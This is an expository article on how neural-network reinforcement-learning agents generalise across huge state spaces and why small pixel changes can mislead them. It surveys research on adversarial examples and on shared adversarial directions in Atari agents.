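# How neural-network agents misread their observations when the state space is too large to enumerate

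## Why agents in very large state spaces rely on neural networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. Researchers have used it to build programs that play video games and Go, and controllers that make robots walk. In a small problem, the program can keep a table with a separate entry for every situation. Large problems have too many situations for this, so a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, replaces the table. The network gives an output for every situation, including those that never came up during learning, and some of these outputs are wrong. A controller that misreads a camera image then makes a wrong movement, and sometimes a change to the image too small for a person to notice is enough to cause the misreading.

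The table does not have this weakness, so this section starts with the table and the point at which it stops being usable.

### Pong as a decision problem

In Pong, one of the earliest video games, two paddles knock a ball back and forth. A player who misses the ball loses the point, and the first player to reach 21 points wins. The agent is the program that moves one of the paddles, and its environment consists of the ball, the opponent and the game console. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, Sutton and Barto (2018) count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. By this rule, even a robot's motors and cameras belong to its environment. One reason to separate them from the agent is that a camera can fail while the program that reads its images stays the same.

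The state is the true situation of the environment at one moment. In Pong, it consists of the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's speed and direction, and the score. The observation is what the agent receives about the state, here an image of the screen. A single image does not show which way the ball is moving, so it leaves out part of the state. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is true of most games on the Atari 2600, the home console used in much of this research. The usual remedy is to give the agent the last few screens together. The Pong agent here gets the last four, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

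About 15 times a second, the agent picks an action: up, down or stay. After each action it receives a reward of +1 if it wins a point, −1 if it loses one and 0 otherwise.

Such a problem is called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The ball's position alone doesn't meet this requirement, because the same position can lead to a hit or a miss depending on how the ball got there.

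The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

With γ at 0.99, a point won 60 decisions later (four seconds of play) counts for about 0.55 of a point won immediately. Without discounting, the return of a whole game of Pong is the agent's points minus the opponent's, a number between −21 and 21.

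A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. Textbooks usually assume the agent receives the state itself and write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. The Pong agent receives only images, so its policy is π(a | o), where o is the observation. The two are equivalent as long as the images show the situation faithfully and the agent reads them correctly.

Finally, a value function gives the expected return. The value of a state, v(s), is the average return from s onwards under a given policy. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the average return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with the correct Q for the best possible policy would need only Q to act optimally, because in every state it could look up the values of up, down and stay and take the action with the highest value.

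### Filling the table

Christopher Watkins introduced a method for learning these values, Q-learning, in 1989. In its original form it is a tabular method: it stores one number for every pair of a state and an action. The agent plays, and each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

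The maximum is over all actions a′ available to the agent in s′. The expression in square brackets is an error, the difference between the old entry and a new estimate that combines the reward just received with the best value the table currently gives for the next state. The step size α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

Suppose all entries start at 0, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.99. When the agent wins a point, the entry for its last action rises from 0 to 0.5. The entry for the action before that stays at 0, because every entry for the next state was still 0 when it was updated. It rises to about 0.25 only when the agent returns to the same state and takes the same action. So the effect of the point spreads back one step per visit, and a rally in Pong takes dozens of decisions.

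This is one reason why a single visit to each entry is not enough. Another is that outcomes can vary by chance. If the opponent sometimes returns a ball and sometimes misses it, one sample is a poor estimate of the average. The proof that Q-learning converges to the optimal values therefore requires that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that every state-action pair continues to be updated forever. Sutton and Barto call this continued updating a minimal requirement, since any method guaranteed to find the best behaviour in general must meet it. An entry that the agent never visits keeps its initial value, because updates to other entries in the table do not change it.

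### How many entries there would be

Four frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 pixels. Each 8-bit pixel can take 256 brightness levels, so there are 256^28,224 possible inputs, or about 10^67,970.

Board games give smaller numbers, but they are no more manageable. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 ways to fill it, about 1.74 × 10^172 according to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia. Not all of these are legal, because every connected group of stones must touch at least one empty point. On 20 January 2016 the computer scientist John Tromp determined the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.08 × 10^170. The entry *John Tromp* on ChessProgramming.org gives all 171 digits.

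A robot has infinitely many possible states, because joint angles and speeds are real numbers. *Approximate dynamic programming and reinforcement learning* (Buşoniu, De Schutter and Babuška) states that exact solutions exist only in the discrete case, so approximation is essential in practice. The simplest approximation is to divide each sensor's range into bins and treat every combination of bins as one state. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a simulated pair of legs that researchers use as a standard test, gives the agent 17 sensor readings. Ten bins for each reading make 10^17 states. A simulator that ran a million steps a second and never repeated a state would need about 3,000 years to visit them all. The table also has to distinguish the possible settings of the walker's six motors.

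The number of cells is far larger for the ant, a four-legged test robot. The older version described in Gym's documentation has 111 readings, so dividing each reading into ten bins gives 10^111 cells. Each additional reading multiplies that number by ten. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Finer bins make the number grow even faster, because each additional reading then multiplies it by more than ten.

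These figures include every possible input, but only a tiny fraction can occur during play. Almost all of the 10^67,970 possible inputs look like the static on an untuned television, and no game of Pong will produce them. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which can hold at most about 10^308 different contents. Apart from a few registers in the console's chips, this limits the number of states in any game that uses only that memory. The ant's possible observations also include many that never occur. The current version of Farama Foundation's *Ant* has 105 readings instead of 111, because the six that described forces on the ground itself were always zero. With ten bins per reading, removing those six leaves only one in a million of the original 10^111 cells.

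Even the reachable states are too many for a table. A rough guess for Pong is about 9 × 10^12 states, if the ball can have 160 by 210 positions and 20 combinations of speed and direction, each paddle 170 heights, and the score 21 by 21 values. At 15 decisions a second, an agent would need some 18,000 years to see each state once. For the ant, the 27 positions and velocities alone make 10^27 cells, without the contact forces. If the laws of motion ruled out all but one in a billion, 10^18 would remain. In Go, about one filling in 84 is legal, which still leaves about 10^170 positions. A program that played a billion games of 200 moves would see at most 2 × 10^11 of them.

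In *Model-Free Episodic Control*, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) stored the situations an agent met, up to a million for each action, and counted how often a new one exactly matched a stored one. In five Atari games the share ranged from about 10 per cent in *Frostbite* and *River Raid* to 60 per cent in *Q\*bert*. These shares are high because the Atari simulator is deterministic and each game began from one of only thirty starting points. In three mazes with a three-dimensional view, where the agent's starting place and direction varied at random, fewer than 0.1 per cent matched. The agent's memory was smaller in the mazes, at a hundred thousand entries for each action, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold drop. The mazes, where nearly every situation was new, are the better guide to what a robot with a camera would meet.

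Sutton and Barto open the second part of their book with this problem. They write that the number of possible camera images is "much larger than the number of atoms in the universe", and that no one can expect to find the best policy for such a problem even with unlimited time and data. More memory would not be enough, they add, because the agent also needs the time and experience to fill the table correctly, and in many of the tasks they care about "almost every state encountered will never have been seen before". The agent therefore needs a way to use the states it has visited to estimate values for the states it has not.

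### What each substitute assumes about unvisited states

The data alone don't determine the value of a state the agent has never visited, so any method that estimates it has to assume something about how the values of different states are related. The Pong table has separate entries for the same ball and paddle positions at 3–2 and at 4–2, so the agent would have to learn to hit the ball again at every score. A person would naturally ignore the score. A function approximator, which replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters, can ignore it too if the formula's form allows that.

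The crudest option is to use coarser bins, which treat all states in a cell as having the same value, with a jump at the border to the next cell. Sutton and Barto give an example with 1,000 states in a row, where the approximator groups neighbouring states. The value for the leftmost group comes out too high because the agent passes through state 100 more than three times as often as through state 1, which pulls the shared value closer to that of state 100. With many sensors, the bins also have to be extremely coarse. Two bins per reading reduce the walker's state space to 131,072 cells, but they show only whether it is leaning forward or backward, not how far. The older ant would still have more than 10^33 cells.

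One can instead describe each state by a list of features, x₁ to x_d, and estimate its value as a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d. The agent learns by adjusting the d weights. An unvisited state gets its value from the features it shares with visited ones, so the estimate's accuracy depends on whether the designer chose features relevant to the return. A weighted sum also cannot represent how the effect of one feature depends on another. In Sutton and Barto's example of a pole balanced on a cart, a fast swing is bad when the pole already leans far over, but good when it is near upright and righting itself. A linear formula misses this unless the designer adds a feature for the combination. Adding all combinations brings back the curse of dimensionality, because raising each of the walker's 17 readings to the power 0, 1 or 2 and multiplying the results gives 3^17, or about 129 million,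 possible features.

In Pong, an agent's score depended heavily on the choice of features. The early features for Atari games recorded which colours were present in which part of the screen, and some versions added combinations of these. The best of four such feature sets scored −19.2 at Pong, close to the worst possible result. A later set, which also tried to identify the parts of the screen under the agent's control, reached −17.4 with twice the training. Liang and colleagues then recorded where colours stood relative to each other, whatever their place on the screen, so that a feature could express "a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel". The average score rose to 4.9, a narrow win. The values were still weighted sums of the features, and the gain came from building in the assumption that the distance between ball and paddle is what matters in Pong and means much the same thing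 anywhere on the screen.

A nearest-neighbour method doesn't need a designer to list features. Blundell and colleagues kept a table of visited states and estimated the value of a new state by averaging the values of the closest stored states, using 11 neighbours in the Atari games and 50 in the mazes. This assumes that states close to each other have similar values, which is often false when closeness is measured on raw pixels. In *River Raid* the background scrolls, and in a maze the light and wall textures change, so two views can differ in most pixels but call for the same action. Two images can also be nearly identical but have very different values. In Pong, if the ball moves a few pixels from just in front of the paddle to just behind it, the image barely changes, but a point that was safe is now lost.

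The method learned fast, and in all five Atari games it was ahead of the neural-network agents early on. But network agents later overtook it in *Q\*bert*, *River Raid* and the simplest of the mazes. Blundell and colleagues attribute the late gains in the Atari games to what they call non-local generalisation, a network's ability to apply what the agent learned in some states to others that are not close to them.

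### Networks and raw images

A neural network is a formula built in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. The gradient of the output lists how fast the output changes when each number it depends on changes a little. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, but the gradient can also be taken with respect to the input pixels. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, such as the changes to an image's pixels. The maximum norm, L∞, is the largest single change, and the Euclidean norm, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 28,224 pixels of the Pong input go up by one level, the L∞ norm of the change is 1 and the L2 norm is 168. If one pixel goes up by 168 levels,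 both norms are 168.

To use a network for Q-learning, one replaces the table entry Q(s, a) by the network's output Q(o, a; w), where w stands for all its weights, and changes the weights after each step of play:

w ← w + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′; w) − Q(o, a; w) ] ∇Q(o, a; w)

The expression in square brackets is the same error as before. The last factor, ∇Q, is the gradient of Q with respect to the weights, and it spreads the correction across the weights in proportion to each one's influence on the output. In other methods, the network represents the policy directly and outputs probabilities over actions. This suits the walker because its motors can apply any force within a range, so it is impossible to check every action to find the one with the highest value. Both kinds of method are called deep reinforcement learning.

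Plaat (2026) recalls in the textbook *Learning to Play* that researchers on computer games long considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate, and that many master's theses had confirmed this. That changed with *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which presented a network that learned to control Atari games with only raw pixels as input. In February 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published a fuller version in *Nature*. Their agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), played dozens of Atari games using one network design, trained afresh for each game, and reached at least 75 per cent of a human player's score in most of them. Such percentages use a scale on which random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 100, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

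Liang and colleagues doubted that DQN had discovered something clever about each game, and tested whether three assumptions built into its structure could explain its performance. Its first layers are convolutional, meaning that they slide the same small filter over the whole image, so a pattern counts as the same pattern wherever it appears. The filters are small, which suits the little blocks of pixels that make up objects in old video games. The input covers four frames, so the network can detect movement. When Liang and colleagues built these assumptions into fixed features with linear weights, the result was competitive with DQN. They also criticised the original evaluation for reporting a single training run per game and for comparing DQN with older methods that had received far less training data.

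So the Atari results do not show that a deep network was necessary. But the competing linear method needed more than 20 million features, even though the Atari has only 128 colours and the backgrounds were simple enough to subtract. An ordinary camera distinguishes about 16.8 million colours, and the relative-position features, which pair every colour with every other at every offset, would number about 10^17. A designer could first merge colours and find the objects by hand, but that work had held the field back. Agents that learn from raw images therefore rely on neural networks, which take the camera's pixels directly and adjust their own features during training. A network's size depends on the engineer's design and does not grow with the number of states.

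### What the network gives up

An agent that uses a table can correct one entry without changing the others, and with enough visits it can get every entry right. Sutton and Barto show that neither is possible with approximation, because there are far more states than weights. No setting of the weights gets every state right, and a better fit for one state means a worse fit for another.

The linear case makes the mechanism visible. Write x(s) for the list of features of state s, and suppose an update in state s₁ finds an error δ. The rule adds αδ x(s₁) to the weights. The value of some other state s₂ then changes by

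αδ × [ x(s₁) · x(s₂) ]

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If features are either 0 or 1, this simply counts the features that both states have. Take two Pong screens with 40 active features each and 36 in common. An update that raises the value of one by 1.0 raises the value of the other by 0.9, whether or not anything has happened there to justify it. A table is the special case in which each state has a single feature all to itself, so the count for two different states is zero and nothing leaks across. In a network the gradients for the two states take the place of the feature lists, at least for small steps. Nobody chooses those gradients, and they shift as training goes on.

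Agents rely on this leakage to give unvisited states sensible values, but it can also give them wrong ones. If the second screen shows the ball just past the paddle, for example, its value should have gone down.

Because a network does not store each state's value independently, Q-learning loses the guarantee it has with a table. It may settle on a poor solution, and its values can even grow without limit. DQN needed additional techniques to train well. One of them, experience replay, stores past steps of play and trains the network on random samples of them. Google Research reports that performance was much worse without it.

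Since the errors cannot all vanish, something has to decide where they go. Sutton and Barto write the objective of value learning as an average over states:

VE(w) = Σ μ(s) [ v(s) − v̂(s, w) ]²

Here v(s) is the true value, v̂(s, w) is the approximation, and μ(s) is the weight of state s, usually the share of time that the agent spends there. The agent's behaviour therefore determines which errors count. Even in the row of 1,000 states, the agent spends about 93 times as much time in the middle state, where each episode starts, as in either end state (1.37 per cent compared with 0.0147 per cent). In a large problem, the agent visits almost none of the states during training, and the rest have a weight of zero. Errors in those unvisited states, however large, add nothing to the objective, so minimising the objective does not require correcting them.

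More training does not necessarily expose an agent to a wider range of states. An agent that has become good at Pong stops losing, so it no longer sees the screens that appear when it is far behind. Agents take occasional random actions to explore, but these rarely lead far from the usual path. Blundell and colleagues ran into the limits of random play when they trained a network to compress game images into 64 numbers, using a million frames from an agent that acted at random. In *Frostbite*, their agent did noticeably worse with the compressed images than with a plain random projection of the pixels. They suggested that this was because a random player does not get very far in the game, so the network had hardly any images of its later stages to learn from.

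In a table, a count of visits beside each entry shows which entries are still blank. A neural network instead outputs a number for each action whether a screen came up ten thousand times in training, never came up, or is pure static, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. During training, later experience can correct a bad number only if play leads back to that screen or to another whose values depend on the same weights. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so the error remains. Unusual play can lead even a very strong Go program into positions it evaluates badly, where it loses, and a slight change to the pixels can have the same effect on an agent that reads a screen.

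## Why small input changes can move a network's output a long way

### One linear unit

A single linear unit, which only adds up its d weighted inputs, is enough to show the effect. Suppose every input may change by at most ε (epsilon), up or down. The change that raises the output most adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each input then contributes ε times the absolute size of its weight, and the output rises by

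ε × ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| )

The Pong agent's input has 28,224 pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel changes by ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, in whichever direction raises the output. Each pixel then moves the output by only 0.0001, but together they move it by 2.8.

Random noise of the same size moves the output far less. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically moves by 0.0001 × √28,224, or 0.017. The worst case is √d times larger, or 168 times here. The chance that coin tosses produce even half the worst case is below 1 in 10^1,500, so testing a network with random noise won't reveal the worst case.

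Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent. A shift of that size is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. Because these images have only 784 pixels, the worst-case shift is only 28 times as strong as random noise, so the attack needs a larger ε than it would on images with more pixels.

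### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f measures how steep it can get. It is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y, where the double bars stand for a norm. The linear unit has L = 2,822 in the maximum norm and L = 16.8 in the Euclidean norm. Both give the same limit for the Pong example, because changing every pixel by 0.001 has a maximum norm of 0.001 and a Euclidean norm of 0.168.

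In a deep network, the constants of the layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a distance can together stretch it at most 1,024 times. The actual stretch is usually smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Many networks replace negative values with zero between layers. This doesn't raise the limit, and it makes the network exactly linear in its input until a change is large enough to switch some unit on or off. Up to that point, the calculation for the single unit applies, with the gradient in place of the weights.

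A good value function has to drop by about a point when the ball slips past the paddle, so it can't be flat everywhere. But if the ball's movement changes eight pixels by 0.5 each, the Euclidean norm of the change is 1.4, and a Lipschitz constant of 0.7 would be steep enough. With that constant, shifting every pixel by 0.001 could move the value by at most 0.12. A network can therefore represent this drop without being nearly as steep as the linear unit. Researchers disagree about why trained networks are so sensitive.

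### Too linear to resist

An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network misclassify it. When Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such images in 2014, the first guesses at a cause were overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear. Engineers prefer nearly linear units because they are easier to train, and the output of a network built from them keeps rising as the input moves in a given direction, much as a single unit's output does.

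If the linear account is right, one step along the gradient should fool a network without further search. One step of the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.25, made a deep network misread 89.4 per cent of images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. Such networks misread about 1 per cent of unaltered digits. An image altered to fool one network often fools another, which the linear account attributes to networks learning similar weights when trained on the same task. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time.

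*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the assumption of linearity by tracing the linear pieces of a network along the line from an image to its altered version. If the network were strictly linear, there would be only one piece. The line crossed many, and the network was more nonlinear in this direction than in random ones. The network is therefore not strictly linear, but small contributions can still add up, because a function can pass through many pieces without its slope changing much. A larger gap in the linear account is that it does not explain why training makes the gradient so large in directions that look like noise to a person.

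### Patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that small input changes can mislead a network because it relies on non-robust features. These are patterns in images that predict the label, although people don't notice them and a tiny change can reverse them. Training for accuracy gives a network no reason to ignore these features, so an attacker can change its output by altering them.

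To test this idea, they altered each training image until a network assigned it to some wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures simply look mislabelled, such as dogs labelled as cats. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should do no better than guessing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the new network got 62.0 per cent right. In a harder version, the false label was always the next class on the list, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer. The network still got 33.4 per cent right. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extended the test to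 five collections of medical images and found such features there too.

Preetum Nakkiran objected in 2019 that one can also make adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues trained on examples of this kind, accuracy on ordinary images was only 11.3 per cent, and 7.8 per cent in the harder version, so the alterations carried almost no usable pattern. They call such cases adversarial bugs. To measure how common bugs are, they checked whether each altered image that fooled a network also moved the average output of four sister networks, which differed only in their random starting weights. One of their several cut-offs counts a successful attack as a bug if the sisters' output moved by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. By that measure, bugs made up 64.3 per cent of successful attacks at ε = 1/255,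 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. So some attacks exploit weaknesses specific to one network, but stronger attacks mostly use patterns that the networks share. These shared patterns may not all come from the data, since networks with the same design could also share quirks of that design.

Learned patterns can't be the whole cause. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples even though they have learned nothing. The theory may also not extend far beyond classifiers. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), a 2023 critique argued that non-robust features are useful only in supervised training, where a network learns from labelled examples. An agent that learns from rewards has no such labels.

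### Nearby errors in many dimensions

A third explanation is geometric and doesn't depend on any facts about networks. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 28,224 dimensions, and a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of the surface. Justin Gilmer and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) that the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when all the errors form a single round cap. Even then, the average is only about 0.014, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.028.

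The theorem holds for any classifier, so it predicts that a network's error rate will limit how far away its errors can be. Gilmer and colleagues trained three networks to tell two concentric spheres apart, and found their boundaries well behaved given how many errors they made. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, derives related limits that do not depend on the shape of the boundary between classes.

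Real images, however, are not spread evenly over a sphere. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) points out that Shafahi's result requires that the data not be too densely concentrated anywhere. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) cites people as evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable, since people seem to classify images robustly with few errors. The theorem also doesn't imply that a classifier must make errors, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust classifier for the concentric spheres. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that sphere geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

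*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) avoids the problem of how images are distributed by applying the argument to an image with random noise added, because the experimenter knows exactly how the noise is distributed. Suppose normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel makes a network misread a Pong screen 1 per cent of the time. Then at least half of the noisy screens lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.23 of an error, although the noise itself has a length of about 16.8. So a network that occasionally fails under heavy noise must also fail under far smaller changes, if someone picks the right ones.

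Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a geometric explanation on trained networks. They started from random static and followed the gradient until a network was over 90 per cent confident that the image belonged to a given class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10. The region that the network labels "cat" therefore extends in nearly every direction of image space, so any other picture lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those that withstood more attacks had lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250 dimensions for the most robust.

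This agrees with their prediction, but the measured dimension partly reflects the vulnerability it is supposed to explain. The images start as static, which already varies in every direction. If a network needs only a slight change to become confident, the finished images are still mostly static, so their measured dimension will be high.

### Too little data, or too few weights

Some researchers suspect that networks have too little data to learn a smooth function. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* discusses a result in which robust learning needs many more examples than accurate learning, but at most about √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. If that figure applied to Pong, it would be about 168 examples, far fewer than the millions of screens agents train on.

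Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in a 2021 paper that if a network with p weights fits n noisy examples, each with d inputs, with error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(nd/p), ignoring constant factors. For a million Pong screens and 2 million weights, this bound is 119. Lowering it to 1 would take about 28 billion weights.

Larger networks should therefore be able to fit the same data more smoothly. This is consistent with an early experiment in which Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged their network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer when they trained it on adversarial examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. They changed the training as well as the size, so the drop may not be due to size alone. The theorem also assumes inputs that vary in all d directions. If Pong screens effectively vary in only 20, the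 figure drops from 119 to about 3. Because the figure is a lower limit, it shows only that a large network can be smooth, and ordinary training may still produce a steep one.

### Overlapping concepts

More recent work examines superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units by using directions that overlap slightly. Reading off one concept then also picks up a little of every other active concept that overlaps with it. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs, which activate few concepts at once, but an attacker can activate many. If 100 concepts each overlap the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target, just as many small pixel changes add up in a linear unit.

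Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could calculate the overlaps between features and predict the best attack. Attacks found by following the gradient had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5 to 98 per cent. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

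Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, had networks represent 100 features with 20 units and found that more superposition generally made a network more vulnerable. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, and the interference between features in a robust network was about half that in an ordinary one. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and had no way to change it, so they could not test whether reducing it makes the network robust.

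These explanations are mostly compatible. Small contributions can add up along a gradient whose direction comes partly from patterns in the data and partly from overlaps inside the network. None of the explanations is generally accepted, and the experiments behind them mainly used classifiers.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A classifier and an agent's value network have the same weakness, but reinforcement learning gives errors more ways to persist and affect behaviour. Value learning minimises the average error over the states that the agent visits. Two networks that give identical values on every visited screen have the same average error, even if one has a gradient a hundred times larger at those screens. This average leaves out the worst error within a small distance of each screen, so theorists have studied objectives based on the largest error.

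Q-learning's training targets also depend partly on the network's own output, unlike a classifier's labels. Each target includes the network's highest action-value estimate for the next screen, so an error in that estimate passes into the value of the screen before it. Using the highest estimate also biases the target upwards. Suppose up, down and stay are all worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The highest estimate is then 0.085 on average. With the 18 actions of the full Atari controller, it is 0.18.

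Finally, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so a small change in the values can change its choice. If the top two Q-values differ by g, lowering the higher one and raising the lower one by slightly more than g/2 each switches the choice. The gaps are often tiny because the agent decides 15 times a second and can usually correct a wrong move at once. If a wrong move only delays a future gain worth 0.8 by one decision, the gap is 0.008 with γ at 0.99. For comparison, the linear unit's output moved by 0.017 under random noise and by 2.8 in the worst case.

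When two actions have nearly the same true value, choosing the worse one barely reduces an agent's return. On average, the return an agent loses relative to perfect play equals the discounted sum of the gaps in true value between the best action and the one it took. In a game like Pong, random noise flips some of these close choices one way and some the other, so the paddle stays roughly in place. An attacker can flip them all the same way until the paddle is too far from the ball to reach it, and by then the gap in true value is about a whole point. The network may also give nearly equal estimates to actions whose true values are far apart, in which case a single flip loses a lot of return.

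### Directions shared across screens and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), Ezgi Korkmaz examined whether one fixed change to the pixels can have this effect throughout a game. Korkmaz calls a direction highly sensitive if a small push along it greatly reduces the expected return but a random push of the same size does not. The definition uses the return because there is no list of correct actions to compare with.

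Korkmaz first proves that such directions exist for a simple linear policy, which takes the action a with the highest score w_a · s. Adding a small multiple of w_b to the input raises the score of action b more than any other, provided the weight lists are not too similar. If the gaps between scores are bounded, the same change gives b the highest score on every screen. If the weights are again of size 0.1, the gaps are at most 1, and the dot product of any two different weight lists is at most half that of either list with itself, then changing each pixel by about 0.0007 is enough. That is less than a fifth of one brightness level.

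The experiments used a variant of DQN on six Atari games. Korkmaz took one random screen from one episode, computed a small change that would switch the agent's action there, and added that change, scaled to a fixed length, to every screen of another episode. Other runs used a direction from a different game or computed a new one for each screen. The length was small enough that random noise of the same length did little harm. An impact of 0 means that the score did not fall, and 1 means that the agent did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action every time. With a method that favours changes to few pixels, Korkmaz obtained these average impacts over ten episodes:

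| Game | New direction for each screen | One direction, same game | One direction, another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Road Runner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| James Bond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Time Pilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In four of the games, reusing one direction on every screen did more harm than using a new direction for each. The recorded actions show that this happened in *James Bond* because the fixed direction kept pushing the agent towards action 12, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles, while new directions pushed it towards different actions on different screens. In *Crazy Climber*, 71 per cent of the changed choices went to a single action, and the agent got stuck where almost any other action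 would have freed it.

Korkmaz concludes that the agents rely on non-robust features that the games share, and reports that the directions also harmed agents trained to resist attacks. The shared directions are a strong result, but their cause is less clear. A pattern useful for climbing a building in *Crazy Climber* is not obviously useful for jumping in *James Bond*, and the networks' common design could also make them sensitive to similar changes. The results depend on the method used to compute the direction. When a second method minimised only the Euclidean length of the change, a fixed direction had an impact of just 0.02 in *James Bond* and 0.12 in *Bank Heist*.

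### Where the sensitive pixels lie

A later method, from *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), maps these directions onto the screen. For every screen in ten episodes, it converts the Q-values into probabilities and computes a gradient, the change to the pixels that would most quickly reduce the probability of the agent's preferred action. It then averages the outer products of these gradients and takes the main eigenvector, which is the single direction that best matches all the gradients together. This direction has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. Screens where another action's Q-value is close to the preferred action's count for more, because the gradient weights each alternative action by its probability.

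Korkmaz reports that in Pong, the image highlights the strip where the agent's paddle moves up and down. The values are positive in the middle of the strip and negative along its edges. So the most sensitive pixels are in a part of the screen that matters for the game, although the changes that exploit them look meaningless.

To compare two sets of screens, Korkmaz takes the main direction from the first set, measures the average squared sensitivity along it in the second, and divides by the highest average for any direction in the second set. A score of 1 means that no direction has a higher average there. Two ordinary runs of the same agent scored 0.99 in *Freeway*, 0.84 in *Bank Heist*, 0.77 in *Road Runner* and 0.49 in *Pong*. When one run was attacked with the second method from the earlier experiments, the score fell to 0.28 in *Bank Heist* and 0.04 in *Pong*, but stayed at 0.95 in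 *Freeway*. Blurring the screens reduced it to 0.08 in *Pong* and 0.27 in *Freeway*. Some of these drops may occur because the agent plays worse and so reaches different screens.

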